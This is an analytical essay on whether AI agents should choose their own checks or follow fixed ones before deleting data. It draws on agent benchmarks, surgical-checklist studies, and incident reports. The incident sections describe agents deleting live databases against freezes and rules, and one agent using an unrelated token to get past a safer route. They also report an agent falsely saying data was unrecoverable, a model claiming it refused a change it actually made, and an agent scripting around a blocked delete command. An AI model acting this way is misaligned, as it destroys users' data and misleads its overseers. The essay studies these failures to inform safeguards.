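Nor do the scores fall when an agent looks up useless facts, so an agent that read everything first would do well. In real use, some skipped lookups are correct. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* proves this for an agent that can check a belief once, with a check that is right more often than not. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) shows that the check can be worthwhile only if the loss *θ* from acting on a false belief satisfies

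*κ*/*p*⁻ < *θ* < *κ*/*p*⁺

where *κ* is the loss from not acting, *p*⁻ is the chance that the belief is false after the check contradicts it, and *p*⁺ is that chance after the check confirms it. Suppose an agent believes that a file has a backup, there is a 10% chance that it is wrong, and the check gives the right answer 90% of the time. Then *p*⁻ is 50% and *p*⁺ is about 1.2%. If keeping the file forgoes 10 points, the check can help only when losing the file would cost between 20 and 820 points. Below 20, the agent should delete the file whatever the check finds. Above 820, it should keep the file, because even a reassuring answer isn't reassuring enough.

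### Learning about a place while working in it

In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents complete tasks separately from how well they know their surroundings. Their method, Task2Quiz, uses 30 text-based games in which an agent walks between rooms, opens containers and matches keys to locks. The agent first attempts a set of tasks that should take it through most of the game. It then answers a quiz, for instance about where an apple is or whether a box is locked. Task2Quiz has 224 tasks and 1,967 questions in total, and software determines the correct answers from the state of the game.

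| Model, with its full history available | Tasks completed | Questions about locations | Questions about properties, such as "locked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 62.5% | 35.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.8% | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2% | 62.9% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 63.4% | 43.7% |

An agent sees where an object is when it enters the room, but it has to try opening a box to learn that the box is locked. Because scores were so much lower on properties like this, the researchers blame too little exploration more than poor recall. Giving three of the models special memory systems didn't consistently help.

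The design of the quiz weakens this conclusion. If an agent never had the chance to learn a fact, the software marks the question as unanswerable so that the agent doesn't lose points for failing to explore. An agent that never tried the box should therefore answer that it can't tell. Low scores on properties suggest that agents guessed or misremembered, as well as exploring too little. When the user's documents are at risk, guessing is more worrying than exploring too little, because an agent that knows it hasn't checked for a backup can still check.

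### When the request says less

*VAGUEBENCH* (Qu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied the wording of requests, using 1,303 pairs of instructions for a simulated household robot. The second instruction in each pair left out details that all three reviewers considered unnecessary. For example, "heat up the bread with the microwave" became "heat the bread".

Success rates fell by 8 percentage points on average, or about a fifth, across four models and two agent designs. GPT-4o's rate fell from 49.1% to 39.5%, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's from 43.5% to 28.4%. Agents also produced more empty plans. A physical robot arm moved the right earphones in five of ten trials when the request named the coloured cubes they were on, but in one of ten when it didn't.

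VagueBench is weaker evidence than the other two tests about whether agents look for the facts that matter, because it removes helpful wording rather than hiding a decisive fact, and its models date from 2024 and 2025. The result still suggests that those agents relied on users to be specific, and someone who types "delete old documents" hasn't been.

### Results for newer models

More recent models still miss unstated facts, though the best find many. In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) tested six models on a simulated company with 3,000 support tickets and 3,506 recorded calls. In one question, the agent has to work out the discount the company owes a customer for poor service. The contract record lists 0%, but on a recorded call a salesperson promised five percentage points for every month in which the customer had to open an urgent ticket, up to fifteen. The agent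 has to find that promise and then check the tickets to reach the correct answer, 15%.

Each agent tried eight such questions three times each. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, and the best agent was right in 18 of 24 attempts. The other four models were right in at most 6 of 24. One of them, Claude Sonnet 5, had answered 25 of 27 questions correctly when the question or a company document stated every rule. The two sets of questions differ in other ways, so hidden facts may not explain the whole gap. The agents only answered questions, and they might have checked more or less thoroughly before a write action.

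In *DOGBENCH*, Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) studied seven agents that edit software documentation, using models including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.8 Max. They traced the causes of problems in 1,267 edits. In 33.1%, the agent never inspected the decisive evidence and relied on a plausible assumption instead. In 30.1%, it stopped at the first page that seemed to need changing. In 27.5%, it saw relevant evidence but didn't use it in the finished edit. Failing to look for facts and failing to use them were therefore both common, as in ACCORD's failure counts. Two of the researchers work for a company that sells documentation agents, but the results are unfavorable to such products.

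*AdaExploreBench* (2026) adds that agents still struggle to notice unannounced changes. If an agent learned last month that the company backs up a drive, it may not notice that the backups have since stopped.

### Why agents don't look

Training may teach agents to finish tasks instead of looking around. *Look Before You Leap: Autonomous Exploration for LLM Agents* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by putting agents in three simulated environments with no task and telling them to explore. It measured the share of important places, objects and rules that the agents discovered within 100 steps. Training that rewarded only completed tasks lowered that share from 28.5% to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and from 22.2% to 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B.

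The researchers then alternated between rewarding completed tasks and rewarding discoveries. In failed runs, the share of steps that sought information rose from 1.0% to 7.5%. Qwen3-4B completed 77.2% of tasks, compared with 73.9% after ordinary training, and 79.5% when it could explore first. This is the best evidence for any of the explanations, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and saw the behaviour change. But they trained only small models, and leading models may respond differently. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5% when told to explore, so at least one leading model could explore thoroughly. Its low score on the phone tasks may have more to do with not recognising when to look.

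Overconfidence is another possible cause. An agent that expects every file to have a backup sees little value in checking. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose between two helpers over 50 rounds. They usually settled on one within the first few rounds, and in many runs they stuck with the worse helper to the end. The documentation agents also put about as much effort into easy items as difficult ones (the correlation between difficulty and effort was about 0.03). An agent that judged the value of information well would presumably have searched longer when it was likely to be wrong.

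Agents sometimes never consider a fact at all, which overconfidence doesn't explain. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions to tasks where agents would come across them. In AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b saw a description of a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in 97.5% of runs and used the command in 0.5%. On a set of command-line tasks, three models found the solution in 79% to 81% of runs and used it in 37% to 50%. To check whether the agents had suspected a trap, the researchers had GLM-4.7 read the reasoning from runs where gpt-oss-120b or GLM-4.7 itself didn't use the solution. It found no sign that they had, and the reasoning usually didn't mention the solution. Agents used the solution much more often when the researchers put it in the request itself.

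This result also counts against the idea that agents miss facts mainly because the facts are buried in long records, since the planted solution was in the latest output when the agent ignored it. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (Liu, 2026) found that forgetting can make agents look up more facts. When software deleted the older part of the record during planning tasks, GPT-5.5's lookups rose from 21.0 to 63.9 per task, and it completed about as many tasks as before. The increase didn't appear in ALFWorld, where agents can observe their surroundings again. Agents apparently look up a fact when they know they need it and can't proceed without it. But an agent can delete a file without knowing whether it has a backup, so it isn't forced to check.

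The evidence on longer reasoning is mixed. On the command-line tasks, gpt-oss-120b used the planted solution in 11% of runs with little reasoning and 37% with a lot, but in AppWorld it hardly ever did so at any setting. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of agents that run experiments, Claude Fable made diagnoses 45% of the time on its low reasoning setting, 61% on medium, and more often still on its default. Longer reasoning may help an agent use what it sees more than it helps the agent look for what nobody mentioned, which would fit the flat scores on the phone tasks. No experiment has yet compared these two effects directly.

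### A test that would settle it

None of these studies compares the agent's own choice of lookups with a list fixed by designers. Researchers could make that comparison by giving the same agents the same clean-up tasks under three conditions. In the first, software looks up five listed facts before each deletion, and the agent can't look up anything else. In the second, the agent has no list and can run any read action. In the third, the agent gets the results for the listed facts and can also look up others. The harm should depend on a listed fact in half the harmful tasks and on an unlisted one, such as a lease still in force, in the other half. Each harmful task should be paired with a nearly identical one in which the deletion is harmless.

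The researchers would have to run each task several times and compare the whole drive before and after, since an agent's own account can be wrong. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports that in 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made a forbidden irreversible change while claiming it had refused to. The researchers would also need about 385 independent runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of harmful deletions prevented.

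If agents that chose their own checks prevented as many losses as agents that also had the list, designers could drop the list for those tasks. If agents without the list missed listed facts but caught many unlisted ones, designers should use both the list and the agent's own choices. The most useful comparison is how often agents look up unlisted facts with and without the list. If they do so less often with it, the list is making them stop early. The software should then hide the list until the agent finishes its own search, and run the listed checks afterward.

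## What was left unchecked in accidents with deployed agents

Nobody has yet run that comparison, so accidents are the best evidence of how checks fail in practice. In three cases from 2025 and 2026, an agent deleted a database that a working product depended on. Most of the evidence comes from the customers who lost data. They knew what they had asked for and what had disappeared, but some were angry with a vendor, and they published only part of what the agents did.

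### Replit: a freeze that no software enforced

In July 2025, Replit's agent, which builds apps from users' descriptions, deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had declared the freeze. He had spent nine days and over 100 hours building an app with the agent. The database held records of more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, the data were real but the app was a demo.

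Lemkin's screenshots show that the agent ran the command db:push after the database appeared empty. Commands with this name usually change a database's structure to match an app's code. Replit was using one database for previewing, testing and running the app, so changing the test data also changed the live data. SaaStr admits that it had never occurred to the team that the test and live databases could be the same.

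The agent had been told about the freeze. Lemkin had repeated his instructions eleven times in capital letters, and a file of standing instructions told the agent to show him every proposed change and wait for permission. The agent therefore overlooked the freeze, though it may have lacked the information that the database was shared. Lemkin's rule was clear about when to check (before any change) and what counted as passing (his permission), but it worked only if the agent followed it. SaaStr writes that users had no way to enforce a freeze on Replit.

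The agent then told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored. He tried anyway and recovered it. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's claim. If a check depends on whether an action can be undone, software should get that information from the backup system, because the agent's answer may be a guess.

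### DataTalks.Club: the right command with the wrong file

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free courses on data and machine learning. He manages its servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform records everything it manages in a state file, and its "destroy" command deletes all the infrastructure listed in that file.

*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, by Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), describes an accident on 26 February 2026. Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to add a second website to an existing Terraform setup. The agent had advised him to keep the two projects separate, but sharing the setup would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also switched to a new laptop and left the state file, Terraform's record of existing infrastructure, on the old one. Without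 that record, Terraform began to build everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it.

Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says he also told it not to touch the live system and to show him a list first. While it worked, he copied an archive containing the old state file to the new laptop. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the record of the duplicates with the record of the live system. It then suggested using "destroy" because this would be simpler than deleting resources one at a time, and Grigorev thought this made sense. The command deleted the database, the network and the servers.

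The setup mistake on the laptop, to which Fortune (2026) traces the loss, is only part of the explanation. With the first state file, "destroy" would have removed only the duplicates. The command became dangerous when the correct state file was restored.

The outcome therefore depended on what the state file contained when the command ran. The agent could have checked this in seconds, since Terraform can list the file's contents and the agent had unpacked the archive itself. Claude Code and Terraform also normally ask for confirmation, but Grigorev was running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission requests, and by his account the command used Terraform's automatic approval.

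Asking only for permission might not have helped, because Grigorev already agreed with the plan. A list of what was about to be deleted probably would have helped, because an hour earlier he had stopped the agent when he saw that Terraform was going to create about a hundred resources instead of the five or six he expected. A confirmation step is far more useful if it shows the person something they don't already know.

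A rule requiring a recent backup would have allowed the deletion. Amazon's cloud service had made one at 2 a.m., about 21 hours earlier, but Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, didn't know that deleting the database would delete its backups too. Amazon's support staff found a copy that customers can't see and restored it 24 hours after the loss.

### PocketOS: a token that opened everything

Jer Crane founded PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. His *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* describes an accident there on 24 April 2026. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when it found that some login details didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

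The agent needed an access token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single command to delete a volume, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database, and its backups were deleted with it. Crane says this took nine seconds. The next morning, when customers arrived to collect cars, the rental companies had no record of their bookings.

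Crane restored a three-month-old copy and wrote that, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the rest. Railway recovered the data soon afterwards. According to Railway's account, given by Mahmoud Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company keeps separate backups in another location, and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups appear unavailable.

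Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be restricted to particular operations or environments, so every token gives full control. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. The accounts are partly compatible, since none of the token types Abdelwahab lists is limited to managing web addresses. A token limited to a test project would still have protected the live data if that data was in a separate project.

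Both Cursor and PocketOS had given the agent written rules. The rule that the agent later quoted prohibits destructive or irreversible *git* commands unless the user asks for them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, but the agent had sent its command directly to Railway. The rule's wording therefore didn't cover the deletion, although its purpose plainly did. Supporters of the agent's judgement expect a capable model to follow a rule's purpose in cases its wording doesn't cover, but this model didn't.

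### What a confession can establish

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment, and that it hadn't read Railway's documentation or checked whether the environments shared the volume. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that Replit's agent likewise told Lemkin it had "panicked instead of thinking".

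These statements are weak evidence of why the agents acted. A language model asked to explain a disaster writes a plausible explanation from the record of the task and the wording of the question. It may have no access to whatever produced the earlier action. Replit's agent was also wrong about whether the data could be restored, which was much easier to establish.

A confession can still give an investigator reason to check the log. The log would show whether the PocketOS agent opened the documentation or requested any information about the volume before deleting it, but not whether the agent considered doing so.

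| | Replit | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact that would have stopped the action | The test database was also the live one | The state file listed the live system | The volume held live data |
| Could the agent have found it? | Unclear, but it knew about the freeze | Yes, by listing the file's contents | Probably, from Railway's records |
| Who had written a check? | Lemkin: show every change and get permission | Grigorev: show the list before deleting | Cursor and PocketOS: general rules against destructive commands and guessing |
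| Did software enforce it? | No | No, and the session skipped the usual prompts | No |

### Later accidents

Similar accidents continued with newer models. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), retells a developer's account from July 2026. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a website's live database. The agent ran a command to compare two versions of the database's structure. This command needs a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties first, but the agent gave it the live database's address. The command reset all 22 tables, and backups restored only some of the data.

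The command's name contains "diff", which programmers usually use to mean a comparison. A check triggered by words such as "delete" or "drop" would have missed the command, and an agent could easily have mistaken it for a read action. This agent behaved better afterwards than Replit's did. It stopped, investigated the damage and told the developer what it had done.

Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds in September 2026. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* identifies the cause in its title. A junction looks like an ordinary folder but leads to a folder stored somewhere else. For example, if a folder called "Archive 2015" contains a junction to the current contracts, a program that deletes everything inside the archive may delete the contracts too. Software can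 detect junctions reliably, but only if somebody thinks to have it check for them.

In another case, even the agent's involvement is disputed. In October 2026 the finished season of a Swedish television show disappeared from a server, and the backup system failed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that a newspaper's unnamed sources blamed an AI agent with access to the server. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor". Both explanations could be true, since a person presumably gave the agent its access.

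*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from Cyera, a company that sells security software for AI, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. These cases can show how checks fail, but not how often, because the number of tasks that agents completed safely is unknown. Nobody publishes a post-mortem when an agent looks up the right fact and leaves a database alone, or when a rule blocks a bad command.

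### How the four views fare

Supporters of fixed checks can point out that the decisive facts were not obscure. In all four database accidents, nobody established whether the target was live before the command ran. A designer could have put that question on a list of required checks years earlier.

Turning the question into a lookup is harder, because each accident would have needed a different one. At Replit, software would have had to compare the connections of the test and live apps. At DataTalks.Club, it would have had to read the state file, and at PocketOS, it would have had to find out which environment the volume belonged to. In the July case, it would have had to recognise one address among a command's options. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next accident has a new cause is 0% if these four share one cause and 100% if each mechanism counts as its own. Four cases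 are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the difference shows why answering a few questions may take many lookups.

A simpler check might work for some of these cases. Railway could require every deletion command to name the environment the sender believes it is changing, and refuse the command if the name is wrong. An agent that mistook the live volume for a test volume would write "test", and the mismatch would stop it. This would work even if the agent had no doubts and Railway knew nothing about its task. Crane similarly proposes requiring a person to type the volume's name or approve the deletion through a separate channel, such as a text message. An agent could type the name itself, so only the separate channel would guarantee that a person was involved.

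The cases count against relying on the agent's judgement alone. If the PocketOS agent mistook the volume for a test copy, that mistake also made checking seem unnecessary, which is the main theoretical objection to letting agents decide. Grigorev's case is more mixed. His agent gave good advice about separating the projects, but he overruled it. He also approved the destructive command, and he doesn't blame the agent. He thinks he would never have unpacked the live state file and then run "destroy" if he had been working by hand. Because the agent worked quickly and he trusted it, nobody was paying attention to the file.

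An impact measure would have depended on the same missing facts, and it could also have been wrong about whether the deletion was reversible. Before the accident, Railway kept a volume for 48 hours if someone deleted it from the website's dashboard, but erased it immediately if a program sent the delete command. An expert who knew only how the dashboard worked would have marked deletion as reversible.

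A policy written for the task might have done better at PocketOS. Fixing login details in a test environment doesn't obviously require deleting storage, so a cautious policy would have blocked the deletion, as long as the software checked every command the agent sent. During Lemkin's freeze, a policy could have prohibited all changes. At DataTalks.Club, however, the task was to delete infrastructure, so a policy would probably have allowed the command that did the damage.

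### What people repaired

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced changes within days, and Grigorev and Railway also made fixes quickly. Most of these changes prevent the agent from taking an action or make the action easier to undo, and few require the agent to check more facts.

| Repair | Part of the check that changed |
|---|---|
| Replit's agent can't modify the live database | Enforcement |
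| Replit flags updates that could remove live data and waits for the user's approval | Trigger and pass rule |
| Replit's agent can consult the company's documentation | Scope, by making more facts available |
| Grigorev reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself | Pass rule and enforcement |
| Grigorev turned on deletion protection in Terraform and at Amazon | Enforcement |
| Grigorev keeps backups that don't depend on the database or on Terraform | None: a loss is easier to reverse |
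| Railway delays every deletion by 48 hours, including deletion of backups | None: a loss is easier to reverse |

Replit's separation of the databases is the most thorough of these. Replit now says the agent experiments on a development database and can read only a copy of the live data. Before an update changes the live database, the user can test it on a temporary copy. The user can still make a mistake. If an update renames a column and the user doesn't confirm that it is a rename, Replit drops the column's data.

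The separation also took time to reach every app. Under Replit's older system, someone who copied an app also copied its database connection, so both apps used the same data. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases in June 2026, almost a year after Lemkin's accident. Agents may also still mix up the two databases. In an undated forum post, *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, a user complains that the agent kept saying they were the same despite repeated documentation. One complaint is weak evidence, but it suggests why blocking changes is safer than relying on the agent's memory.

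Lemkin's other problem, the freeze, is only partly solved. Masad promised a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything, but SaaStr doubts that this is a true freeze. Such modes can also have bugs. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which an agent deleted files despite an instruction to run nothing, after which Cursor acknowledged a critical fault in its planning mode.

Grigorev was unusually careful about backups when he made his repairs. Every night, software restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a simple query to confirm that it works. This checks whether the backup can be restored, not only whether it exists. He also keeps independent copies in case the original disappears. His test and live systems still share one Amazon account, because separating them fully would be too much work for one person.

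He would rather limit what an agent can access than filter its commands. He recalls a post about a coding agent that wasn't allowed to use the standard command for deleting files, so it wrote a short program that deleted them. The story is second-hand, but the PocketOS agent did something comparable when it used a token from an unrelated file. Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through a newer Railway service with short-lived access and a fixed set of tools, and claims that an agent can't go rogue there. That claim is too strong, because an agent that can also read a powerful token on the user's computer can bypass the safer service, just as the PocketOS agent bypassed the dashboard.

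Railway's 48-hour delay can help even when nobody predicted the agent's mistake. It would have saved PocketOS's data, because Crane noticed the loss at once and contacted Railway within ten minutes, but it would help much less with a lease that nobody misses for months.

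## Fixed procedures and discretion among human experts

Anthropic defends letting its model use judgement by comparing it with experienced senior professionals, whom people trust to work without rigid checklists. Yet thousands of hospitals now have surgeons go through a checklist at every operation. Psychologists have compared expert judgement with simple formulas since the 1950s, and economists and lawyers have worked out when it is better to give someone discretion. This research is about people, but it is far older and larger than the research on agents.

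### Surgical checklists

In 2008, the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist for surgery. The surgical team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items have a definite answer, such as whether the patient has a known allergy, but others are open-ended. Before the first cut, for example, the surgeon describes any critical or unexpected steps, and the anaesthetists raise any concerns specific to the patient. The WHO thus decided when the team checks and some of what it checks, and left the rest to the team.

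*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 treated afterwards, at eight hospitals in eight countries. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Complications fell in both richer and poorer countries. Deaths clearly fell in the poorer countries, from 2.1% to 1.0%, but the drop in the richer ones, from 0.9% to 0.6%, could be due to chance.

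Some of the improvement has an obvious cause, such as staff giving antibiotics properly to 83% of the patients who needed them, up from 56%. But at one hospital in a rich country, 94% of patients were already getting all six of the safety steps that the researchers measured. That figure didn't change, and complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The team conversations may have helped, or the staff may have worked more carefully because they knew they were being studied. Haynes and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations.

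The results in Ontario were much weaker. From July 2010, the province made hospitals publish how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 100,000 operations before adoption with a similar number afterwards, at 101 hospitals. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The margin of error for the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, so a modest benefit is possible, but anything like the halving in the first study is ruled out.

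Both studies compared one period with another, so anything else that changed could have affected the results. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues used a stronger design in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, randomising the order in which five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals started using the checklist. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% in operations where staff used all three parts. The fall was 7.5 percentage points instead of 8.4 when the researchers counted every operation after the checklist was introduced, including those where staff skipped parts. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could again be due to chance.

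Reviews of the literature support checklists, but only weakly. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, examined three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. All three found fewer complications and about a quarter fewer deaths with checklists. But González Mariño rated confidence in them as critically low, partly because of flaws in how they combined results and assessed bias from unpublished studies. In addition, most of the underlying studies were observational.

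### Ticked but not done

Ontario's patients had less to gain because 61% of them went home the same day, compared with about 10% in the eight-hospital study. That study also had a local leader at each hospital and training from the researchers, while Ontario required no formal team training.

The most instructive explanation is that many teams may not have carried out the checks. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations at first and in at least 98% later. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard who wrote an editorial on the study, doubted that compliance was so high, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

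*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) used video recordings of 45 gynaecological operations in one operating room. The teams started the first two parts of the checklist every time, but they completed only 47% of the items. According to the patients' records, they completed 89%.

For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues interviewed 51 Canadian nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists about why staff don't always follow the checklists. Several said that staff marked the list as complete when it wasn't. One surgeon said nurses tend to tick it because a manager would otherwise ask why the operation went ahead. Hospitals had also rewritten the list to suit their existing routines, sometimes removing the moments when the whole team was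 supposed to talk. Only 22 of the 607 doctors invited took part, so the interviews are better evidence of why staff mark unfinished lists as complete than of how often they do it.

Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the surgical checklist in only 39% of operations. The odds of death fell sharply for those patients but not for the others. Urbach and colleagues think much of this difference comes from which patients got the full checklist, rather than from the checklist itself, because a team rushing to save a dying patient is more likely to skip it.

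Software can prevent most false ticks on a checklist by running the checks itself. For example, code can query the backup service before each deletion, so the agent doesn't have to report that it checked. Open-ended items are harder to enforce. An agent told to "consider whether anyone still needs this folder" can claim that it did without doing so, much as a surgeon can mumble that there are no concerns. Designers can require the agent to name the file or record it consulted, and software can confirm that the agent opened it, but software can't confirm that the agent thought about what it read.

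### Formulas against clinicians

Checklists specify what experts should look at, while other research tests how experts use the facts they have gathered. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions about people, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend, with predictions from simple statistical formulas. The formulas did as well or better in nearly every study he found.

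Later reviews confirmed this on a larger scale. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, conclude from 136 studies that formulas almost always predict as well as or better than human judgment. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in the 2000 meta-analysis *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally good.

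One reason is that a formula always gives the same symptom the same weight, while a clinician may give it more weight on Monday than on Thursday. The exact weights matter little. Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that formulas with equal weights often beat experts too. Equal weights are useful when an agent deletes documents, because its designers have few recorded losses from which to estimate weights. They could give a file one point each for a recent backup, a year without being opened and ownership by the user, and let the agent delete only files with three points.

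These studies, however, compare ways of combining data that somebody has already collected, so they are evidence about the pass rule and much weaker evidence about scope. If a formula has no entry for whether the lease is still in force, using it won't lead anyone to read the lease. Someone could accept all of Meehl's evidence, adopt a fixed pass rule, and still want an expert to choose what to look up.

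### The broken leg

Meehl saw this limit himself. He imagined a formula that gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. If the family doctor then reports that the professor has just broken a leg, it would be unreasonable to keep relying on the formula, because it doesn't account for the injury that will keep the professor at home.

People who are allowed to depart from a fixed procedure tend to see exceptions where there are none. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers could overrule the test's recommendations, which might have helped when they noticed something in an interview that the test had missed. But the managers who overruled it more often ended up with workers who left sooner. On the whole, they seem to have overruled it because of bias or mistaken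 judgment.

Discretion looks better in sales forecasting. *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four supply-chain companies, where staff could adjust a computer's predictions. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments helped more than small ones, which often made forecasts worse, probably because staff made large changes when they knew something specific, such as a coming promotion, and small ones when they had only a hunch. Upward adjustments were also much less likely to help than downward ones, which suggests that staff were too optimistic.

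How often overriding a formula helps depends on how often the person has a definite fact that the formula lacks, so there is no general rate. A designer can ask an agent for such a fact. For example, an agent that wants to depart from a deletion rule might be required to cite a clause in a lease, and software could refuse an override that cites nothing.

How often an override has to be right also depends on whether it prevents an action or allows one. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that deleting a file adds 10 points and losing a needed file with no copy subtracts 500. If the rule allows a deletion and the agent keeps the file, the override scores better on average as long as more than one in 50 such files is needed and has no copy. If the rule protects a file and the agent deletes it, the override scores better on average only if fewer than one in 50 is. Overrides by an agent with mediocre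 judgement could therefore be useful for keeping files but dangerous for deleting them.

### Freedom within limits

Economists study the same choice under the name of delegation. Bengt Holmström's *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984) describes a principal who must rely on a better-informed agent with different preferences. The principal can't pay the agent to behave differently and can only decide which actions to permit.

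Suppose a clean-up of a drive much larger than 1 terabyte should free *x* terabytes, where *x* is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1. If the agent frees *a* terabytes, the designers' loss is the squared error (*a* − *x*)², so large mistakes count for much more than small ones. The agent learns *x* exactly by looking at the drive, but because its training rewarded it for freeing space, it always aims to free *b* = 0.2 terabytes too much.

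If the designers fix the amount in advance, the best they can do is 0.5, and their average loss is

∫₀¹ (0.5 − *x*)² d*x* = 1/12 ≈ 0.083

If the designers give the agent full freedom, it is wrong by 0.2 every time, for a loss of 0.2² = 0.040. The agent's knowledge reduces the loss by more than its bias adds.

The designers can do better still by letting the agent choose any amount up to 0.8. When *x* is below 0.6, the agent frees 0.2 too much, as before. When *x* is above 0.6, it wants more than 0.8 and has to stop there. The average loss is

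0.6 × 0.04 + ∫ from 0.6 to 1 of (0.8 − *x*)² d*x* ≈ 0.029

The cap works because it binds only when *x* is between 0.6 and 1, and 0.8 is the average of that range. In those cases, it replaces an amount that is always too high with one that is right on average. When the amount is below the cap, the designers still benefit from what the agent knows.

The advantage depends on the size of the bias. With a bias up to 0.5, the best cap is 1 − *b*.

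| Agent's bias *b* | Fixed amount | Full freedom | Freedom up to the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

An unbiased agent needs no cap. At a bias of 0.3, full freedom is already worse than a fixed amount, but capped freedom is clearly better than both. At 0.5, the agent always reaches the cap, so the designers might as well fix the amount.

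The designers could also ask the agent what it found and then decide for themselves. Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) explains why this can be worse than letting the agent decide. An agent that wants to free more space than the designers do has a reason to exaggerate, and designers who know this will discount what it tells them. With a bias of 0.2, the agent can credibly convey only whether *x* is above or below 0.1. The designers' loss is then about 0.061, which is worse than if they gave the agent full freedom. The argument assumes that the agent distorts its reports strategically, which a language model may not do. If it does, the same problem could affect approval prompts that show the user only the agent's own description of the files.

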